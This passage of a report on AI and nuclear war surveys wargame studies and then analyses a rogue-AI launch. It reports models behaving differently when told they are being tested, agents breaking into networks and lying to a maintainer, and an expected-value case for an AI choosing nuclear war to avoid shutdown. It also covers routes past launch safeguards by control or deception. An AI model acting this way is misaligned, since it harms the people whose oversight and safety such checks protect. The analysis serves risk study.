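| Countries | Two invented states | Nine real nuclear-armed states |
| What the percentages count | Games in which the model reached a level at least once | Individual answers |
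| Tactical or other nuclear use | 64% to 86% of a model's games | Under 2% of a model's answers |

Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of individual choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn, the lowest rate in the benchmark, and each choice is independent. It would then choose a nuclear option at least once in about 74% of its games. At the highest rate, 23%, it would do so in 98%. This largely explains why nuclear signaling was nearly universal in Payne's games.

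Counting nuclear use per game rather than per turn doesn't fully explain Payne's high figures. With a 2% chance per turn, a model would use nuclear weapons in about 28% of its games, far below what Payne reports. Some of the remaining gap comes from counting threats against cities as "tactical use". Decisions in a game are also linked, because a rival's escalation gives a model a reason to respond. The benchmark has no rival that responds, no territory to lose and no final turn.

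### Goals and training texts

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory offer a simpler explanation: models escalate when someone gives them a goal. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players could set their own aims and describe their moves freely. Apart from some nuclear demonstrations, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

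They ran each version only a few times and do not consider the question settled. Unlike Payne's game, theirs left the goals open and had no menu of actions, and either change could explain why the results differed. They propose testing the two features separately in a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario. Like Payne's game, the benchmark used a menu, yet the models hardly ever chose nuclear use, so a menu alone does not seem to be enough to make them choose it.

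An experiment that gave models a much stronger goal supports the same conclusion. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, that a launch would win immediately and that there would be no retaliation, and did not mention civilians or morality in the prompt. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use.

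Four of the nine models launched in at least 83% of runs in every version, even when their side was certain to win without launching. GPT-5.2, one of the four, launched in at least 93%. Yet it recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its benchmark answers and never deliberately chose full-scale war in Payne's games. The experiments gave it completely different tasks, though its underlying training had presumably changed little between them.

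Other models were easier to sway. When victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% in Japanese. In the original English runs, it launched in 1 of the 13 where it mentioned moral considerations and 11 of the 17 where it did not. Each condition had 30 runs of an artificial problem in which launching carried no penalty, so the results do not show how the model would weigh a strike against a rival that could retaliate.

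*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) looks instead to the training texts for an explanation of the models' behavior. The classic works on nuclear strategy are largely about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders think.

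This is plausible but incomplete, because the same model may be restrained in one experiment and launch in almost every run of another. The two explanations are also compatible, since a model that has to win may draw on texts about winning, which are mostly about coercion. League and Dawson noticed something similar in games about the Napoleonic Wars, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. The models were apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation.

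It would not be very reassuring if goals turned out to be the main cause, because an official who consults a model in a crisis will usually tell it the country's goals.

### Models that know they are being tested

A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to launch a full-scale war against another country, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied in their chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with one extra sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values.

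That sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and the score fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 26.8 to nearly zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answer for 17 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models when it was included. This was mainly because success and public support counted for less, as the models did not consistently give civilian deaths more weight.

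The extra sentence is blunter than anything a model would normally find in a prompt, and the scenarios did not mention nuclear weapons. Even so, if a model rarely recommends using nuclear weapons in a safety test, that might be partly because it is being tested. The opposite error is also possible, since a model that takes a scenario for a board game may treat nuclear weapons as just another move, as Touchent's results suggest.

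The models that Payne and Jensen's team tested have been superseded, so the percentages for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4 may not hold for current models. Chupilkin tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but his questions were too different from theirs to show whether newer models are more cautious about nuclear weapons. The sensitivity to wording and format is more likely to last, since it has appeared in several generations of models from different companies.

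### What this means for a model that advises a human

Payne's models acted as leaders, a role nobody proposes giving them. The models in the benchmark and Touchent's experiment gave advice, which is closer to real use, but no human received it. None of these experiments shows whether a president or a general would decide differently after reading a model's recommendation. Jensen and colleagues want researchers to study this next.

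The results still help show what could go wrong. A recommendation to make a nuclear threat is a more realistic concern than a recommendation to launch. Officials would probably question a model's suggestion to destroy a city, but a nuclear threat can look like a moderate choice between doing nothing and using force. Jensen and colleagues worry that such threats could seem more normal if AI tools readily suggest them.

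On 42% of the escalation prompts, DeepSeek's five runs included both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. With answers this inconsistent, an official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model gave it, then show colleagues only that answer. Two departments could also ask the same model the same question and get opposite advice, each believing that the software had confirmed its view.

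The person who writes the prompt would also have a lot of influence. The stated goal, a deadline, the country or even the language can change the model's recommendation, and a leader reading a one-page summary would probably not see these details. In a crisis, the prompt is likely to contain features associated with escalation in these experiments, such as a goal and little time to achieve it.

A model could also misjudge the adversary. In two of Payne's deadline games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of a major nuclear attack because it had often failed to carry out its threats. Gemini also mentioned that the empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike. GPT-5.2 then made the nuclear move that ended each game. Human analysts make this mistake too, but a leader might expect software to be better at anticipating a change in an adversary's behavior.

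*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a lack of emotion, which people often list as a strength of AI, may be a weakness in a crisis, because leaders sometimes need to put themselves in their opponents' place.

Language models could still be useful in a crisis. A model could list objections to a plan or suggest how an adversary might interpret a military move, and a wrong suggestion would do little harm if people had time to reject it. Models can also propose restraint. In the benchmark's arms-control scenarios, every model that rejected the listed options proposed cooperating under certain conditions. An official could therefore ask directly for concessions and ways to end the crisis, instead of waiting for them to appear in a model's answers.

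Before a government relied on a language model for advice in a nuclear crisis, it would have to test the exact version it planned to use, with the same instructions, documents and software, because changing any of these could change the advice. It could run each simulated crisis many times, with and without a deadline, and from the adversary's side as well as its own. Officials would then need to see how much the answers varied, because they couldn't tell that from a single confident answer.

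## Whether a rogue AI could start a nuclear war

The models in those experiments chose nuclear options because researchers had asked them to play a leader or advise one. In the Terminator scenario, an AI starts a nuclear war for its own reasons. The argument that this could happen needs four premises:

- An AI acquires aims that conflict with ours.
- It gains the means to cause nuclear use.
- It prefers nuclear war to its other options.
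- Nobody stops it in time.

The first premise has much better support than it did a year ago. The case for the other three has changed less.

### Aims that conflict with ours

The argument that a rogue AI could start a nuclear war doesn't assume that the AI is malicious. One common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model so that people rate its answers more highly. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warn that this rewards a model for getting a high score, whether or not it is trying to help. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that both regard the method as a temporary fix. If a capable system developed an unintended long-term aim, it would have a reason to resist being switched off or retrained, because either could stop it from pursuing that aim.

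Christiano made the strongest current case for taking this seriously in November 2026. He heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after.

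His estimates depend on how fast companies develop AI. The first below comes from the lectures, and the others come from an interview in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

| Event | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover within three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| AI takeover within one year | None stated | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
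| AI takeover within one year | Developers go full speed without precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence within one year | Development does not slow down | Maybe one in three |

Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, and he admits that few people share this view, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He changed his mind partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. In Toronto he also described a British government test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude lied to the maintainer of a software project and used fake identities to pressure him.

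Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says Christiano had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His change of mind is therefore more informative than a warning from someone who always expected disaster. But his numbers are still one expert's judgment, and there are no past takeovers to check them against.

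In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' real networks during tests (Biddle 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). Biddle compares this to a guided missile that veers off course after humans launch it in a test. The comparison is fair, because the models were carrying out tasks that people had given them. The incidents are good evidence that a capable model may go far beyond what its operators intended, but much weaker evidence that a model has formed a lasting aim of its own.

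They also provide very little evidence about nuclear systems. A company's network is usually connected to the internet and run by people who don't expect a test to lead to an attack on it. Getting into one does not show that a model could forge a launch order or make a missile crew obey it.

Christiano's 10% is an estimate of the risk of an AI takeover, not of the risk that AI will start a nuclear war. His definition of a takeover does not mention nuclear weapons, and AI systems might take control without using any. If one takeover in ten involved nuclear use, a figure invented here for illustration, his estimate would imply a risk of about 1% over the year from successful takeovers. Failed attempts would add to that, since an AI could cause a war without gaining control.

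### Two routes to a launch

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. It considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear use, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. A government might deliberately put AI into the decision chain, AI might deceive people into using the weapons, or it might take control of the process without authorization. A rogue AI would have to take control of weapons or get humans to launch them, unless a government had already delegated launch to it.

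The two routes run into different safeguards:

| Safeguard | Against direct control | Against deception |
|---|---|---|
| Codes that authenticate an order | Strong, if the AI cannot obtain them | Almost none, because the leader's order is genuine |
| Crews who must carry out the order | Strong, because software can't turn their keys | Weak, because crews expect to obey a valid order |
| Separation from the internet | Strong but not complete | Weak, because false information can arrive through news or intelligence reports |
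| Independent sensors | Little direct effect | Strong against a fake missile attack, weak against a fake political threat |
| Time and direct contact with the adversary | Helpful only if people notice the intrusion | Strong, if leaders use them |

Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, is skeptical that AI could seize a military's weapons. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he recalls being responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid, because people operated it and it was mostly offline. Armed forces also replace old equipment slowly. The American nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, until 2019.

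This argument is persuasive for equipment that needs a crew, and launching American land-based missiles still takes officers in several places. It is less reassuring about the future, because the United States is replacing much of its nuclear command system with newer technology. Offline systems also need maintenance and new software, so their safety depends partly on the people with access to them. An AI that could persuade or deceive those people would have an advantage over ordinary malware. Steckler's experience was also with American conventional forces, which may not be a good guide to how every nuclear-armed state protects its weapons.

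An AI could also try to start a nuclear war through deception, which RAND divides into "soft" and "hard" disinformation. Soft disinformation would be messages about an adversary that convince leaders a nuclear strike is necessary, while hard disinformation would be manipulated technical data or signals. In either case the AI would not need to control a weapon. The real president would order the strike with the correct codes and the crews would carry it out, but the reason for the order would be false. Launch procedures can confirm who gave an order much more easily than whether the order rests on a mistake.

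AI can already mislead people in this way by accident. The false report about the Chinese ship is one example, and Biddle stresses that the model behind it was under direct human supervision. Singer writes in AI Frontiers that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online. A rogue AI could deceive people deliberately, and might time the deception for a crisis.

But deception would give the AI much less control over the outcome. A leader who believed a false report might call the adversary, order a conventional strike or wait. The AI would have to keep analysts, advisers and perhaps allies from discovering the truth, and any of them might have information it had not tampered with. Deception is therefore easier to begin but unreliable for an AI that specifically wants a nuclear war. It would suit an AI that only wanted to distract governments or set them against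 each other, though such an AI might still cause a war by misjudging how they would react.

RAND's team reported that they could find "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons. Extinction means the death of every human being, a much higher bar than nuclear war, so the finding does not rule out AI causing a nuclear war.

### Why an AI would want a nuclear war

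AI runs on chips in data centers, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians. The chips come from a few very complicated factories that depend on suppliers around the world. A large nuclear war would destroy much of this and kill many of the people who keep the rest working. Electromagnetic pulse could also damage electronics far from any explosion, though *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) treats its effects as highly uncertain, with minor electrical disturbances at the mild end. An AI therefore could not safely assume that its hardware would survive.

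RAND's requirements for an AI that could wipe out humanity include the ability to survive without human maintainers. No current system comes close to meeting this requirement, because it would need robots that could run power stations, mines and chip factories, and repair one another.

Some people who worry about takeover reply that an AI could wait until such robots existed, or could rebuild from a small number of robots, chips and solar panels. Waiting makes sense, but an AI that already controlled a robot economy would have less need for a nuclear war. Rebuilding is much harder to believe, because the robots and solar panels would wear out, and replacing them requires long supply chains that the war would have broken.

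Another reply is that the AI might want to threaten nuclear war rather than start one. Steckler, though he doubts the wider scenario, mentions that an AI that controlled a powerful asset such as the American nuclear arsenal might make fighting back look too risky. If humans gave in, the power grid the AI depends on would survive. But the AI would need direct control of weapons, which is the harder route, and humans would have to believe that it would carry out a threat that might destroy it too.

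An AI might also choose war because every other option was worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI could achieve 10% of its aim by obeying humans, all of it by taking over an intact world, 20% by taking over a ruined one, and nothing if it tried to take over and failed. A quiet takeover with a 30% chance of success would be worth 30% of its aim on average. Starting a nuclear war that gave it a 50% chance of ending up in control would be worth 10%, the same as obeying. But if people were about to switch the AI off, obeying would be worth nothing, and if a quiet takeover had also become impossible, war would be its best option.

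GPT-5.2 reasoned similarly on the last turn of Payne's mineral game, but that shows only that a model can follow this logic. The example suggests that an AI would be most dangerous in this respect when it was strong enough to cause a war but too weak to win any other way.

An AI might also not care whether it survived. It might have an aim it could complete before the power failed, or give no weight to what happened afterward. We can't rule this out, because under the first premise, training has already produced aims nobody intended. However, a nuclear war would serve only a small share of possible aims better than a working economy would.

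The dependence objection is a good reason to doubt that an AI would want a nuclear war any time soon. It gives much less reason to doubt that an AI could cause one unintentionally, for example by attacking a military network for some other purpose and setting off a crisis between two governments. That would not be the Terminator scenario, because the third premise would be false, but it would be just as dangerous for people in the affected cities.

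### Whether anyone would stop it

Steckler expects the obstacles to a takeover to compound, because an AI might overcome any one of them but would have to overcome them all while people became more alert to the danger. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes an older version of this argument, pointing to physical limits and several natural checkpoints where researchers could step in.

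The main disagreement is about how much time people would have. Steckler is thinking of armies, which take decades to change, while Christiano is thinking of AI companies, where systems could improve very quickly once they were doing the research themselves. He doubts that those companies would notice a problem in time or respond appropriately. He also thinks they would find it hard to slow down, because a rival could steal their models or methods and race ahead. Hinton compares human oversight of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

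Both could be right, because an AI might escape its developer's control within weeks and still be unable to fire a missile. Steckler's argument matters more for the direct route, since the AI would have to deal with physical equipment and the people who operate it. Speed and intelligence matter more for deception, and slow military procurement offers little protection against it. The AI would be deceiving the same people who were in a position to stop it, and they couldn't recall a missile if they learned the truth after launching it.

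The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) points out that weak oversight could make very powerful AI itself a threat. For high-risk uses, including systems close to nuclear weapons, it recommends approval rules that get stricter as the risk rises, independent reviews, audit logs and tests of how people work with the software. Audit logs could help investigators trace a false report to its source, as long as the AI could not alter them. These measures are also useful against ordinary mistakes, so a government can adopt them without deciding how likely a rogue AI is.

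### Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

In the Terminator story, machines start a nuclear war as the first step in trying to exterminate humanity. RAND's study is the most direct attempt to find out whether that could work. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

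For the nuclear case, they imagined that an AI had somehow gained the ability to launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They concluded that some people would probably still survive, for these reasons:

- People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all.
- Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
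- There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland with radiation.

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, which would make extinction very hard to cause. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

The other two cases worried the team more. They could not rule out extinction from engineered diseases, and found that mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, although it was unclear what AI would contribute. In every case, an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep operating without human help. Vermeer says an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but thinks someone could plausibly create one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

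Scouras also concludes that nuclear war is a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. He adds that the consequences are highly uncertain, and if the war hit many cities, nuclear winter might kill more people than blast, radiation and fallout. Scientists disagree about how bad that winter would be. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* describes four decades of research by independent scientists who found that nuclear war could drastically cool the climate and cause agriculture to collapse. Billions could starve in such a war without humanity going extinct, so RAND's result is no reason to worry less about nuclear war.

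The finding also depends on the size of today's arsenals. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* agrees with the title for current arsenals but points out that the world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War, about six times RAND's figure. The world is much richer now and could afford even more. RAND's team also recognized that an AI might combine methods, such as releasing a disease and then using nuclear weapons on the surviving population centers. Survivors of a collapse would also be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

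Critics also make the more basic objection that people can't list every method available to something much more intelligent than they are. This is true, but it makes the claim almost impossible to test. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the study, told its author that a concrete example would have helped. The objection is fairly weak for nuclear weapons, because greater intelligence would not increase the number of warheads or the amount of fuel in a city. It is stronger for diseases, because an AI might design a new one.

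Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons and investing in AI safety research, but he opposes shutting down AI development. He thinks people care too much about its benefits to give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Christiano's narrower proposal would pause improvements to training algorithms while companies fixed their security, which he thinks would take at least some months and possibly as long as a year.

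## How the Terminator idea spread from film into policy

Filmmakers showed computers starting nuclear wars decades before RAND asked whether AI could kill everyone. *The Terminator* is the best-known example, but the films differ in what goes wrong. In some, the machine turns against people. In others, it makes a mistake or does exactly what its designers intended. Officials who mention "Skynet" in speeches tend to leave out these differences.

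### Faulty, obedient and hostile machines

A faulty machine misreads the situation. The remedy is better testing, independent checks and people who can overrule it.

When an obedient machine carries out instructions that turn out to be disastrous, the problem is in the instructions, so making the machine more reliable would not help. People would have to avoid giving such instructions or keep a way to cancel them.

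A hostile machine has aims of its own, so people would have to stop it from acquiring them, or keep it away from weapons and be able to switch it off.

| Film | What the machine does | Why | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Invisible Boy* (1957) | A supercomputer takes control of a robot and several people, and tries to rule the world from an armed satellite | It wants power | Hostile |
| *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | A Soviet "doomsday machine" makes the Earth's surface uninhabitable after one American bomber gets through | Its designers set it to answer any nuclear attack and left no way to stop it | Obedient |
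| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | The computer in charge of American missiles joins with its Soviet counterpart and rules by threatening nuclear attack | Its makers gave it the task of preventing war | Obedient in its aim, hostile in its methods |
| *WarGames* (1983) | A military computer puts a simulated Soviet attack on live warning screens, then tries to launch real missiles | It can't tell a game from a war | Faulty |
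| *The Terminator* (1984) | Skynet, a defense computer network, starts a nuclear war and builds robots to kill the survivors | It sees all humans as a threat | Hostile |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) | An AI called the Entity shows a Russian submarine's crew an enemy that isn't there, and their own torpedo sinks them | It wants to escape human control | Hostile |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | The Entity takes over the nuclear powers' arsenals one by one | It plans to wipe out humanity and survive in a bunker | Hostile |

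Singer writes in AI Frontiers that *The Invisible Boy* was arguably the first film to bring AI and nuclear weapons together. The machine in it was already hostile, so that idea was there from the start rather than developing gradually in later films.

In *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged American general starts the war by sending bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviets have a doomsday machine but have not yet announced it, so it has deterred nobody. The real Perimeter system had the same weakness because Moscow kept it secret.

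*Colossus* is the hardest of these films to classify, and probably the closest to what AI safety researchers now worry about. The computer's makers seal it inside a mountain so that no enemy can tamper with it, which means they can't switch it off either. It then pursues the goal they gave it in a way they never wanted.

The first *Terminator* film barely explains why Skynet attacks. In the 1991 sequel, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it responds by firing missiles at Russia because it expects Russian retaliation to kill its enemies at home. Skynet's attack therefore depends on a deterrence system that humans built. Humans play a larger role in *The Final Reckoning*, where the American president comes under pressure to attack other countries before the Entity can use their weapons, so frightened people could start the war before the machine does.

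In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, made a short film called *Artificial Escalation*. It is set in 2032, after the United States and China have put AI throughout their nuclear command systems to give commanders better information and more time. In a crisis, the two sides' systems escalate faster than the commanders can follow. The machines are not hostile; they malfunction in some ways and follow instructions in others. The plot is close to the "flash war" that military analysts describe.

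### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

*WarGames* is the clearest case of a film affecting policy. In it, a teenager looking for computer games breaks into WOPR, the computer that runs war simulations for the American missile command, and asks it to play "Global Thermonuclear War". By the end, the computer has learned that "the only winning move is not to play". The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* calls this the film's most memorable line.

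The plot of *WarGames* owed a lot to people who knew the real systems. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker recalls consulting Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND. Ware told him an outsider could get into NORAD's computers because staff left connections open so they could work from home at weekends. Lasker and his co-writer also met General James Hartinger at NORAD. By Lasker's account, Hartinger liked the film's message, mentioned false alarms, and complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to "get humans out of the loop". The accident in the film closely resembles the false alarm of November 1979, when simulated attack data reached live screens.

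Lasker's parents were friends of the Reagans, and he arranged for the president to see the film at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after its release. Four days later, at a White House meeting, Reagan described the plot to a group of officials and members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". This account is from the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, excerpted in MEL Magazine. Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off a series of memos, working groups and studies, which ended 15 months later in National Security Decision Directive 145.

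The directive is public apart from a deleted passage. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) warns that government systems are "highly susceptible" to interception and unauthorized access by foreign states, terrorists and criminals. It requires agencies to secure any system that handles classified information. It also sets up a steering group under the national security adviser and gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) broad responsibility for setting security standards and examining government systems for weaknesses. The published text does not mention the film or address who or what may launch a missile.

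An earlier draft makes the film's role look smaller, though still real. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) has a CIA cover note dated September 7, 1983. According to the note, a National Security Council staff member had convened a working group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, about 12 weeks after Reagan's question. The note also describes the addition of computers as a significant change in the policy's scope, and the NSA's new role as controversial.

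The timing fits Kaplan's account, and a worried president would likely want to add computers. But neither the draft nor the note mentions *WarGames*, and the government already had a policy to revise. The film probably sped up a change that specialists such as Ware had wanted for years. The War Zone overstates the episode's importance by calling it the dawn of serious government cybersecurity.

The effect of *WarGames* on Congress is easier to see. Lawmakers watched clips from the film at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Representative Jack Brooks did not want an agency that spies on foreigners involved in Americans' everyday computing, and Congress passed his bill taking back some of the NSA's new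 authority.

Washington acted on the warning about intruders in *WarGames*, but there is much less evidence that it acted on the film's warning about letting a computer control the missiles. David Scott Lewis, the hacker who partly inspired the main character, told MEL Magazine that the United States and Russia took systems offline and put more humans in the loop because of the film. He offers no documents, and the directive does not support his claim. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, denies that movies changed the president's nuclear policy. He says Reagan had formed his views on nuclear weapons well before the Camp David screenings, although he thinks the film reinforced them.

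### What officials mean by "Terminator"

References to *The Terminator* came later and usually concern a different problem. In January 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed what he called the "Terminator Conundrum" at the Brookings Institution. Garamone's *Vice Chairman* quotes him asking what happens when a vehicle that can kill "is powered by artificial intelligence", and how anyone would know what was in its mind. He was talking about drones, ships and ground vehicles. Defense One's *As AI advances, military leaders mull the 'Terminator conundrum'* (2016) noted that under the Pentagon's rules only a human operator could order a strike.

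Selva returned to the theme that August, warning that a state or armed group might break any future convention on autonomous weapons and create "something like a Terminator", with no conscience (Garamone, 2017). The Defense Department's article, which European Security carried as *DoD Studies 'Terminator' Weapons Conundrum, Selva Says*, opened by suggesting that the idea behind the films might not be "so far-fetched".

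Other officials mention the films to reassure people. In October 2016 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, complained to the New York Times of "so much fear out there about killer robots and Skynet". *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (Perlongo, 2016) reproduces his answer that the Pentagon had in mind something more like Iron Man, the comic-book hero in a powered suit, and that there would "always be a man in the loop".

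China has used the film to criticize the United States. On March 11, 2026, a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, about American use of AI in Venezuela and Iran and the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of companies' models. Jiang replied that giving algorithms power over life and death risked a loss of control, and that the dystopia in *The Terminator* "could one day come true". The ministry published the exchange in Chinese and English as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* explained the reference as a future in which AI-controlled robots fight humans.

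The first film contains two machines, the robot assassin and Skynet. Selva was clearly thinking of the robot, while Jiang could have meant either. Only Work mentioned Skynet by name in these remarks, and he was answering a question about autonomous weapons. The films have therefore given officials a common vocabulary for machines that kill on the battlefield, but officials rarely use it to discuss nuclear war, which is how Skynet wins.

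The claim that the *Mission: Impossible* films influenced policy is more doubtful. President Biden watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David in 2023, shortly before he signed an executive order on AI. Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity, the film's rogue AI, "helped inspire" him to sign it. The source was an Associated Press interview with Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him. Reed said only that if Biden had not already been concerned, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

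Drezner, in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, rereads the Associated Press report and concludes that the film hardly mattered in a long process. Biden's science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. Biden had also seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, which Drezner thinks affected him more than the film did. His argument is convincing because after *WarGames* the president asked a general a question and got an answer, whereas Reed described only Biden's mood.

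### Whether the films change what people believe

Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that he is "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate" on autonomous weapons (quoted in ICDS, 2018). He wonders whether people would fear such weapons at all without the films. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to find out with a survey experiment, which they describe in Good Authority.

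Carpenter and Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterward. If thinking about the films makes people more fearful, the first half should have been more opposed to the weapons. Carpenter and Young also tested whether opposition rose when the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

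- Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference.
- Answering the film questions first made no significant difference in the sample as a whole.
- People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons.
- Among the most devoted fans, answering the film questions first made the opposition stronger.

Carpenter and Young conclude that Americans dislike autonomous weapons mainly because of concerns about the weapons themselves. When they asked people to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that using the words "killer robots" in a ban campaign's name did not affect support for it.

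The finding about labels is the most solid, and it is evidence against the accusation that campaigners frighten the public with a phrase. The difference between fans and everyone else is harder to interpret, because people who watch a lot of science fiction may differ in other ways that affect their views. The questions were in random order, so fans' stronger reaction is better evidence that the films had some effect. But it comes from a small part of the sample and could be due to chance.

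The experiment also could not test Scharre's question. Nearly every American adult has grown up with *The Terminator*, including many who have never watched it, so there was no comparison group unfamiliar with the story. The experiment reminded people of films they already knew, so it measured only the effect of the reminder. If a lifetime of such stories has shaped everyone's views about equally, this survey would not have detected it.

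Research on other kinds of fiction shows that stories can change political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not cause the loss of trust in politics that critics of the genre usually predict. Because these results concern attitudes to political action, we can infer little from them about fear of machines.

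Later research on autonomous weapons has mostly shifted from fiction to the circumstances in which an army would use them. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a 2026 experiment in four countries, starts from an apparent conflict between earlier surveys, which find that the public opposes these weapons, and American experiments, which suggest that support depends on the situation. If opinions are that flexible, a film seen years ago is unlikely to have settled them. Carpenter and Young also did not ask about nuclear weapons, so their findings apply only indirectly to the fear that AI will start a nuclear war.

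Films may matter more to the few people who work on policy. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter draws on interviews with leading advocates of a ban and on attending their campaign events. Her blog post *Friday Nerd Blegging* suggests that science fiction jokes act as a social "lubricant", easing arguments between people who disagree about something serious. She also observes that journalists and independent bloggers did most of the science fiction framing, and the campaign groups much less. On this view, the films help people talk to one another without necessarily changing anyone's mind.

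### A misleading story or a useful warning

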